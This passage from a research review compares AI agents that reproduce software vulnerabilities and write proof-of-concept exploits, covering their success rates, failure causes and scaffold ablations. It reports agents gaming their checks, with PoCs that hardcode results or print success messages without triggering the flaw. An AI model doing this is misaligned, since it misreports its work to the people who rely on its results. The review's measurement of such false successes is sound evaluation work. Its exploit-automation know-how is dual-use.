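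The test machine affected which devices were easy. It had an ARM processor, as did the Xiaomi router that accounts for six successes. On an ordinary Intel or AMD machine, agents would have needed an emulator for that router, and some of the six runs might have failed, though other devices might have become easier.

A language model assigned both the scores and the failure labels. It had to cite a file or log line for every point it gave, which makes the scores easier to trust than the labels. He et al. present three runs in detail to show that the scores match the evidence, but they report no comparison with human labels for the full set. Any labeling errors probably affect the counts of simulations and failures to obtain firmware the most, since the two categories overlap so much.

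### CVE-GENIE and building from source code

CVE-GENIE also starts from a CVE entry, but it gives its agents much more to work with. Before they start, it downloads the vulnerable source code and collects the advisory, the patch and any published PoC. Ullah and colleagues ran it on 841 flaws in open-source projects, and it reproduced 428 (51%). They allowed up to three attempts per flaw, each limited to $5 and 45 minutes.

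Their 60-flaw trial, described earlier, gives the clearest counts by stage. Setup accounts for 62% of the 45 failures and exploits for 36%.

These counts record only the first stage at which each attempt failed, so they exaggerate the importance of setup. If the 50% success rate for exploits also held for the 28 applications that the agents couldn't set up, perfect setup would raise the number of full reproductions from 15 to about 28. Perfect exploit writing would raise it to 30. On that assumption, the two stages were about equally important, even though setup accounts for nearly twice as many failures.

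Ullah and colleagues also describe why different models failed at setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly gave up, Qwen 3 often described the steps without running them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash made frequent syntax errors in its tool calls. The last two are tool-use failures. Counting failures by stage would class them all as environment failures, even though the software itself may have been buildable.

Agents that did run the steps made other mistakes. Some installed the latest version of a package when they needed the vulnerable one, and others assumed, without checking, that a server had started. Either mistake can make a correct PoC fail later, and a reader could then blame the PoC.

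Setup also caused most of the variation between attempts, and at least some setup failures are accidents that a retry can fix. In one case, the agent broke its own environment by changing a system setting that lists where to find programs, and a retry from a clean start succeeded. With repeated attempts, Ullah and colleagues reproduced 38 of the 60 flaws.

The balance between build and exploit failures is different in the full set of 841 flaws, but only for attempts that exceeded a limit. These attempts account for 198 (48%) of the 413 flaws that CVE-GENIE didn't reproduce. About 80% of them ran out of money. In these, the agent was stuck on the build about 41% of the time and on the exploit about 59%.

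The larger share for exploits may partly reflect prices. An agent that reaches the exploit stage has already spent part of its $5, and CVE-GENIE uses the more expensive o3 at that stage. Ullah and colleagues give no similar split for the other 215 failures, which would include builds that failed without exceeding the budget.

Success depended heavily on the type of software. CVE-GENIE reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries and frameworks, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs. Liu and colleagues found that agents handle libraries much better than services with several components. Compiled languages such as C, C++, Rust and Go caused the most setup problems.

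Missing instructions made some projects nearly impossible for these agents. They never got past the build stage for any of the flaws in Discourse, a discussion forum. Its main instruction file only links to outside documentation, which the agents couldn't open, and they spent their budgets searching the code. Access to that documentation might have prevented these failures without any change to the model.

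Ullah and colleagues also retested the system with less information on 15 flaws it had already reproduced. Without the patch, it reproduced 10. The patch had helped the agents locate the flaw, and in one case the agent explored irrelevant code until it had spent its budget. Without the advisory, the system reproduced 11, and most of the failures involved setup or verification. With only the description, it reproduced 9.

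Advisories often describe the affected configuration, and an agent without one can evidently fail at setup because it lacks information about the flaw. Environment and security knowledge therefore aren't entirely separate. But agents had already reproduced all 15 flaws, so the results could only get worse, and a difference of one flaw means little.

### Build failures and PoC failures in other studies

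The share of failures that come from setup varies enormously between studies. The table shows the studies that give counts, with ReproBench for comparison.

| Study | Failures | Getting the software running | Triggering the flaw | Both, or another cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReproBench | 434 | 408 (94%) | No separate group | 26 (6%) |
| CVE-GENIE, 60-flaw trial | 45 | 28 (62%) | 16 (36%) | 1 (2%) |
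| TAILOR | 88 | 52 (59%) | 16 (18%) | 20 (23%) |
| Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino | 31 | 5 (16%) | 15 (48%) | 11 (35%) |

In *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025) had GPT-4o build containers and write exploits, with occasional human hints. They reproduced 71 of 102 flaws. They attributed 15 of the 31 failures to code that never exercised the vulnerable function, 5 to problems setting up the environment, 6 to both, and 5 to outside obstacles, such as a special build that didn't work in their containers.

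Setup probably matters less in Lotfi and colleagues' results because most of the targets were libraries, such as TensorFlow, which an agent can often install with a single command. They also labeled failures differently, allowing a failure to count under both causes, as six did. Labeling each failure by its earliest blocker would assign those six to setup, but setup would still account for only 11 of the 31 failures.

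In one of their successes, the pipeline wrote a correct exploit for a flaw in sudo, a program that lets users run commands as an administrator, but the exploit failed at first because the installed package was already patched. The package's old version number suggested it was vulnerable, but Debian, the Linux distribution that supplied it, had added the fix. The researchers then built the original vulnerable version and reproduced the flaw. If they had stopped earlier, someone reading the run might reasonably have concluded that the model misunderstood the flaw, when the problem was in the setup.

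TAILOR (by He and colleagues, a different team from the one behind ReproBench) reproduced 34 of 79 flaws that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce, which shows that many of those failures were avoidable. TAILOR checks that the right software version is running before it attempts an attack. It also used a newer model and had a larger budget than CVE-GENIE, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the checks.

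A published PoC helped TAILOR only moderately. Among flaws with an official severity score, TAILOR reproduced 64.5% of those whose public record links to a PoC and 53.1% of the others. Agents that can start from an existing PoC have less security reasoning to do, but TAILOR still failed to reproduce more than a third of the flaws with a linked PoC.

*NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) tested only flaws with a public PoC. The agent had to write a recipe that builds a virtual machine with the vulnerable software, runs the PoC and checks the effect. Using a cheap DeepSeek model, it succeeded on 60 of 110 flaws taken from CVE-GENIE's set.

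The 90-minute limit ended 32 of the 50 failed runs. It also stopped two runs that had already produced a valid recipe. Since the agent could start from an existing PoC, much of the time probably went into the environment and the test, but Nguyen and colleagues don't separate the time spent on each. A stronger model might have finished sooner.

The agent in *NICE* doesn't seem to have passed off imitations as successes. A second model ran the tests and found no false claims among the agent's 58 reported successes, and the researchers found none in the 12 successful recipes they reviewed. They designed the framework to discourage imitations by accepting only a fixed set of checks as proof of success, such as whether a user has gained administrator rights. The real software was also easier to get, because the package collection the agent used holds more than 80,000 packages and keeps old versions.

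## Whether added analysis, planning or tools recovers failed tasks

Some researchers build systems to fix one particular kind of failure, which also tests how common that failure is. For example, if agents fail mainly because they can't work out how an input reaches the flaw, giving them that path should rescue many failed runs. The most useful figure is the share of failed tasks that the added component recovers, because relative gains look large when the starting success rate is low.

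### Giving the agent the path to the flaw

*Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (Desai, Shafiuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes PAGENT, a system that gives an agent the results of static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, and dynamic analysis, which observes the program while it runs. PAGENT starts from the source code and the line where the flaw is.

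The static part lists the chain of functions from the program's entry point to the faulty one. It also names the type of error and the condition a PoC has to break, such as an index staying within its buffer. It doesn't provide the input bytes that make the program follow the chain, so the agent still has to work those out.

When a PoC fails, the dynamic part reports how long the program ran, where it started and how much of each function it executed (its coverage). For a LAMP file with an outdated checksum, a coverage report would show that the viewer never reached the copying step. In one of Desai and colleagues' examples, the flaw was in code for one type of processor, but inputs could end up in the code for a similar one. The agent used the coverage report to identify the problem and corrected the setting that selects the processor.

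Desai and colleagues tested PAGENT on 203 CyberGym flaws from ten projects. It triggered 130 of them (64%) with DeepSeek 3.2 and 86 (42%) with the weaker DeepSeek 3.1. CyberGym's GPT-5 agent triggered 56 (28%), although it had the description and the crash trace. The headline gain of 132% is the increase from 56 to 130, so it reflects both PAGENT's analysis and the change of model.

The ablation is more informative because it keeps the model fixed. The relative gains in the paper imply roughly these success rates:

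| Help given | DeepSeek 3.1 | DeepSeek 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 14% | 24% |
| Static analysis only | 32% | 37% |
| Static and dynamic analysis | 42% | 64% |

The 14% starting rate is the least certain figure. It assumes that static analysis alone raised DeepSeek 3.1's success rate by 133%, as stated in the ablation. Elsewhere, the paper attributes a 132% gain to both kinds of analysis together, which would make the starting rate 18%.

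The full system recovered about a third of the flaws that DeepSeek 3.1 failed on without help, and about half of those that DeepSeek 3.2 failed on. Static analysis supplies the path to the flaw, which is part of the security reasoning, and coverage supplies feedback that the standard CyberGym setup does not provide. The stronger model gained much more from coverage (27 percentage points versus 10), perhaps because it was better at working out what to change.

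The success rates are somewhat inflated because a PoC counted if it crashed the vulnerable version, and 32 of PAGENT's PoCs also crashed the fixed one. If all 32 are among the 130 successes, only 98 (48%) would pass CyberGym's before-and-after test. Desai and colleagues think coverage caused many of these crashes because it led the agent to run as much code as possible, including code unrelated to the flaw.

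The gain over GPT-5 also depends heavily on one project. GNU binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs, accounts for 105 of the 203 flaws. PAGENT with DeepSeek 3.2 triggered 64 of those, and GPT-5 triggered 19. On the other 98 flaws, PAGENT triggered 66 and GPT-5 triggered 37.

### Static guidance, notes and plans with newer models

*Mastermind* separately tests PAGENT's static-analysis half on 200 CyberGym tasks with newer models. The agents also had the usual description of the flaw and up to eight 15-minute attempts. The table shows how many tasks they solved.

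| Method | GPT-5.4 mini | GLM 5.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 85 | 109 | 126 |
| Independent attempts with static guidance | 86 | 122 | 141 |
| Attempts with notes on earlier ones | 106 | 134 | 154 |
| Notes and a trained planner | 120 | 142 | 169 |

Static guidance recovered a net 15 of GPT-5.5's 74 failures (20%), 13 of GLM 5.1's 91 (14%) and 1 of GPT-5.4 mini's 115 (1%). These shares are much smaller than Desai and colleagues' results imply. One likely reason is that agents with a description and eight attempts often find the path by themselves. The test also left out coverage, and when the static analysis failed on a task, the agent got the standard prompt. There was also some conflict of interest, since PAGENT was a competitor to the system that *Mastermind* introduces.

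That system is based on the theory that agents can usually carry out a plan but often choose the wrong one. After a failed attempt, it saves the plan and the result as notes for the next attempt. A small model, trained on 260 other CyberGym tasks, then writes a new plan covering where to look, what kind of input to build and how to check it.

The notes alone recovered 28 of GPT-5.5's 74 failures. After two attempts, GPT-5.5 had solved 50.0% of the tasks with notes and 38.5% without them, so feedback helps more than a second attempt alone. Shi and colleagues' experiment with feedback after a failed run had no such control for a second attempt without feedback.

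The trained planner recovered 15 of the remaining 46 failures. An untrained planner with the same notes solved 145 tasks, fewer than the notes alone, so adding a planning step isn't enough. With the trained planner, 5 tasks ended in the wrong crash, down from 20 with the untrained one, and 26 never crashed, down from 35. Much of the benefit of training therefore came on tasks where the agent could already crash the program but hadn't triggered the intended flaw.

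Another experiment varied only the plan given to GPT-5.4 mini. The model solved 23.5% of tasks with no plan and 24.0% with a plan written from the ordinary task information. It solved 32.0% when it received the level 3 material directly, and 39.5% when another model had turned that material into a plan. This last plan contains facts about the fix as well as advice, so the gain over no plan isn't due to planning alone. But the model also solved more tasks with this plan than with the raw material, which suggests that turning facts about a flaw into a plan is a separate difficulty.

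The paper's text gives 54 as the number of tasks that ended in the semantic failures described earlier, but its results table gives 49.

Three of the 31 tasks that GPT-5.5 never solved with the full system may be faulty. When the researchers ran the reference PoC for each of these tasks, it crashed both the vulnerable and the fixed version. Wang and colleagues' checks should have caught such cases, so either the two setups differed or the checks missed a few faulty tasks.

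### Separating a wrong plan from faulty code

*A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Cve2PoC, a system that tries to diagnose each failure before repairing it. Cve2PoC studies the description and the code, writes a plan of attack, and turns the plan into a PoC. If the PoC fails, a language model scores its code from −1 to 1 and the plan from 0 to 10. Depending on the scores, the system corrects the code, rewrites it from scratch or makes a new plan.

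With DeepSeek-V3.2, Cve2PoC reproduced 82.9% of 387 flaws in JavaScript packages, compared with 71.6% for the penetration-testing scaffold CAI and 55.8% for OpenHands with the same model. On a second set of 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python, the rates were 54.3%, 33.9% and 22.2%, respectively.

The researchers removed one part at a time on the JavaScript set:

| Version | Success rate | Tokens used |
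|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.9% | 6.1 million |
| No planner | 53.7% | 2.9 million |
| No diagnosis of failures, only simple retries | 59.7% | 6.1 million |
| No record of earlier attempts | 72.1% | 9.9 million |

With the planner, the system reproduces about 63% of the flaws that it fails on without it. Liu and colleagues report, without giving counts, that most failures without the planner came from a wrong attack or a misunderstanding of the flaw, whereas most failures of the full system were coding errors. Part of the planner's benefit may come from extra work, since the system used more than twice as many tokens with it.

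Diagnosing failures recovered about 58% of them. A larger token budget can't explain this benefit, because simple retries used just as many tokens. Without the diagnosis, the system often kept making similar corrections to a plan that couldn't work. However, the component that the researchers removed to test this also stores earlier attempts, so the gain isn't all due to sorting failures by cause.

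Liu and colleagues don't report how often the system took each of the three repair routes or how many flaws each route recovered. Those counts would help show why attempts failed. The full system averaged only 1.8 iterations per flaw, so most flaws can't have needed many repairs.

The one case described in detail shows that counts of planning failures could mislead. The first proof of concept reached the flaw in a JavaScript package without triggering it, so the system adjusted the code. The next attempt couldn't load the package at all. After a rewrite, the system still made no progress and twice asked for a new plan. It succeeded once it switched to an environment that already had the package installed. Both requests would be recorded as planning failures, although the obstacle was the environment.

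The scoring rules make this kind of mistake likely, because a PoC that crashes immediately gets a low score for its plan even if the plan is sound and the only problem is a missing package.

The successes are also somewhat uncertain. Cve2PoC checks for a message that the PoC prints to indicate that it triggered the flaw, and uses a language model to judge unclear cases. A PoC can print this message without triggering the flaw.

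### Apparent successes that miss the flaw

*I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Its system, PoC-Gym, has models write PoCs for 20 flaws in Java projects, with up to ten rounds of feedback. A PoC passes if it runs without an error and prints a success message. The researchers then compared the code each passing PoC had executed with the known location of the flaw.

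To test whether static analysis helps, the model was also given a trace in some runs, meaning a possible path from untrusted input to a dangerous operation. The PoC then had to reach the end of that path to pass. Each flaw had up to five traces, and the table counts a flaw if at least one trace led to a success.

| Model | Passed without a trace | Reached the real flaw | Passed with traces | Reached the real flaw |
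|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Total (of 60) | 52 | 22 | 31 | 21 |

Traces reduced the number of false successes from 30 to 10 but didn't increase the number of real ones. Counting every run separately, 58% of the passing PoCs missed the flaw in runs without a trace, compared with 33% in runs with one.

Gezgin and colleagues read the PoCs that had passed without reaching the flaw. Besides the hardcoded results, imitations and legitimate uses mentioned earlier, they found a PoC that printed a success message even when its own check failed, and "force-try" PoCs, which search a library for methods with promising names and call them with different inputs until something works. A model that writes a force-try PoC probably doesn't know the path to the flaw.

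Traces didn't produce more real successes, but a missing path could still be the main obstacle, because many of the traces were wrong. An earlier version of the paper reports that 60% of them were invalid and that a quarter of the model-written descriptions of the flaws were unrelated to the actual flaw. A wrong trace sends the model to the wrong code and then makes the test reject a PoC that triggers the right flaw. Gezgin and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces, because adding them changes both the prompt and the test a PoC must pass.

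The false successes can also distort other results. Relying on the success message would have suggested that traces made agents worse, with 31 successes instead of 52. Added analysis, planning or tools can likewise seem to recover failed tasks when they only produce more convincing false successes.

### A vendor's scaffold experiment

The company depthfirst reports that better scaffold design raised the CyberGym success rate by about 90%. It has a commercial interest in finding that scaffolds matter, but it does publish the effect of each change, measured on 50 tasks:

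| Change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Basic agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% |
| Same agent with GPT-5 | 30% |
| Explanation of how the benchmark runs a PoC | 38% |
| Permission to edit and rebuild the program | 41% |
| A separate agent that traces data through the program | 48% |
| Helper agents for small tasks | 51% |

The finished system solved about 53% of roughly 1,320 other CyberGym tasks. The 90% improvement is relative to the 28% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it includes the effect of switching to GPT-5. With GPT-5 throughout, the rate rose from 30% to 53%, equivalent to recovering about a third of the failures, although the two rates were measured on different tasks.

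Explaining how the benchmark works takes the least work of any change and is one of the most effective. Agents had been writing plausible PoCs, seeing no crash, and concluding that the test setup was broken. Once the instructions stated that a correct input would crash the program, they kept trying. These failures were not due to a missing tool or any particular difficulty with the flaw. PAGENT's instructions also tell the agent to keep trying until it gets a crash, which may have added to PAGENT's lead over the GPT-5 agent.

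An agent that can rebuild the program can add messages that show how far its input gets. At first, this option raised success by only three points, because the agent often ignored it and kept submitting PoCs. Success rose another seven points when a separate agent was assigned only to trace the data and add the messages. A tool can therefore look useless in an ablation simply because the agent doesn't use it well.

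With 50 tasks, though, three points amounts to one or two tasks, and even the eight-point gain from the explanation could be partly luck. The company also acknowledges that it designed the system specifically for CyberGym, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of general-purpose agents.

Independent results on the same ideas are mixed. Desai and colleagues got a large gain from coverage, but depthfirst found it too noisy. Pu and colleagues' kernel agent did just as well without a debugger. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, four scaffolds running GPT-4.1 differed by only about two percentage points, although none let the agent see inside the program on the server.

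### Why a recovered task doesn't prove the cause

An added component can make a failed task succeed for reasons unrelated to its purpose. PAGENT's static analysis is meant to supply missing reasoning about the path to a flaw, but it also reduces how much code the agent has to read. Binutils has about 3.8 million lines of code, and an agent with a short list of relevant functions uses much less of its context on the search. If the run had failed because the context was full, the analysis would still fix it, and the original failure would look like a reasoning failure. The helper agents in depthfirst's system have the same double effect, since they keep the details of each small task out of the main agent's context.

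Extra attempts can make up for weak reasoning. If an agent has the right idea in only one attempt out of ten, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

GPT-5.5 solved 47 of *Mastermind*'s 200 tasks on its first attempt and 126 within eight attempts. Repetition alone recovered 79 of the 153 initial failures (52%), with the same model, tools and information. In many of these cases, the agent probably reasoned badly at first and better later, so the recovery doesn't show that a lack of attempts caused the failures.

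Different fixes can also recover the same task. With the level 3 material, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks in a single attempt, a net gain of 73 over its first attempt without it. This gain almost certainly overlaps with the gain of 79 from repetition, so adding them to account for 152 of the 153 failures would count some tasks twice. *Mastermind* reports that each approach also solved tasks the other didn't.

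A failed repair is just as hard to interpret. The agent may not have used the new tool, as happened at depthfirst, or the added information may have been wrong, as with many of the Java traces. The run may also have had a second problem that the repair didn't address. In *Mastermind*'s ablation with GPT-5.4 mini, the trained planner alone added 6 successes to the 85 from independent attempts, and notes alone added 21. Together they added 35, so unless luck explains the difference, at least eight of the recovered tasks seem to have needed both.

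The fairest test of an added component runs the agent with and without it, allowing the same number of attempts, budget and information each time. *Mastermind*'s test of static guidance comes close, and the gain there was much smaller than in the original study. Even a fair test measures only what helps a particular model. Shortly after depthfirst's experiment, Anthropic reported a CyberGym score of 50% for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly as high as depthfirst's specialized system had reached with GPT-5. By August 2026, depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026) described CyberGym's main task as close to saturation among the leading systems. A better model would probably also have fixed many of the failures that a better scaffold fixed in 2025.
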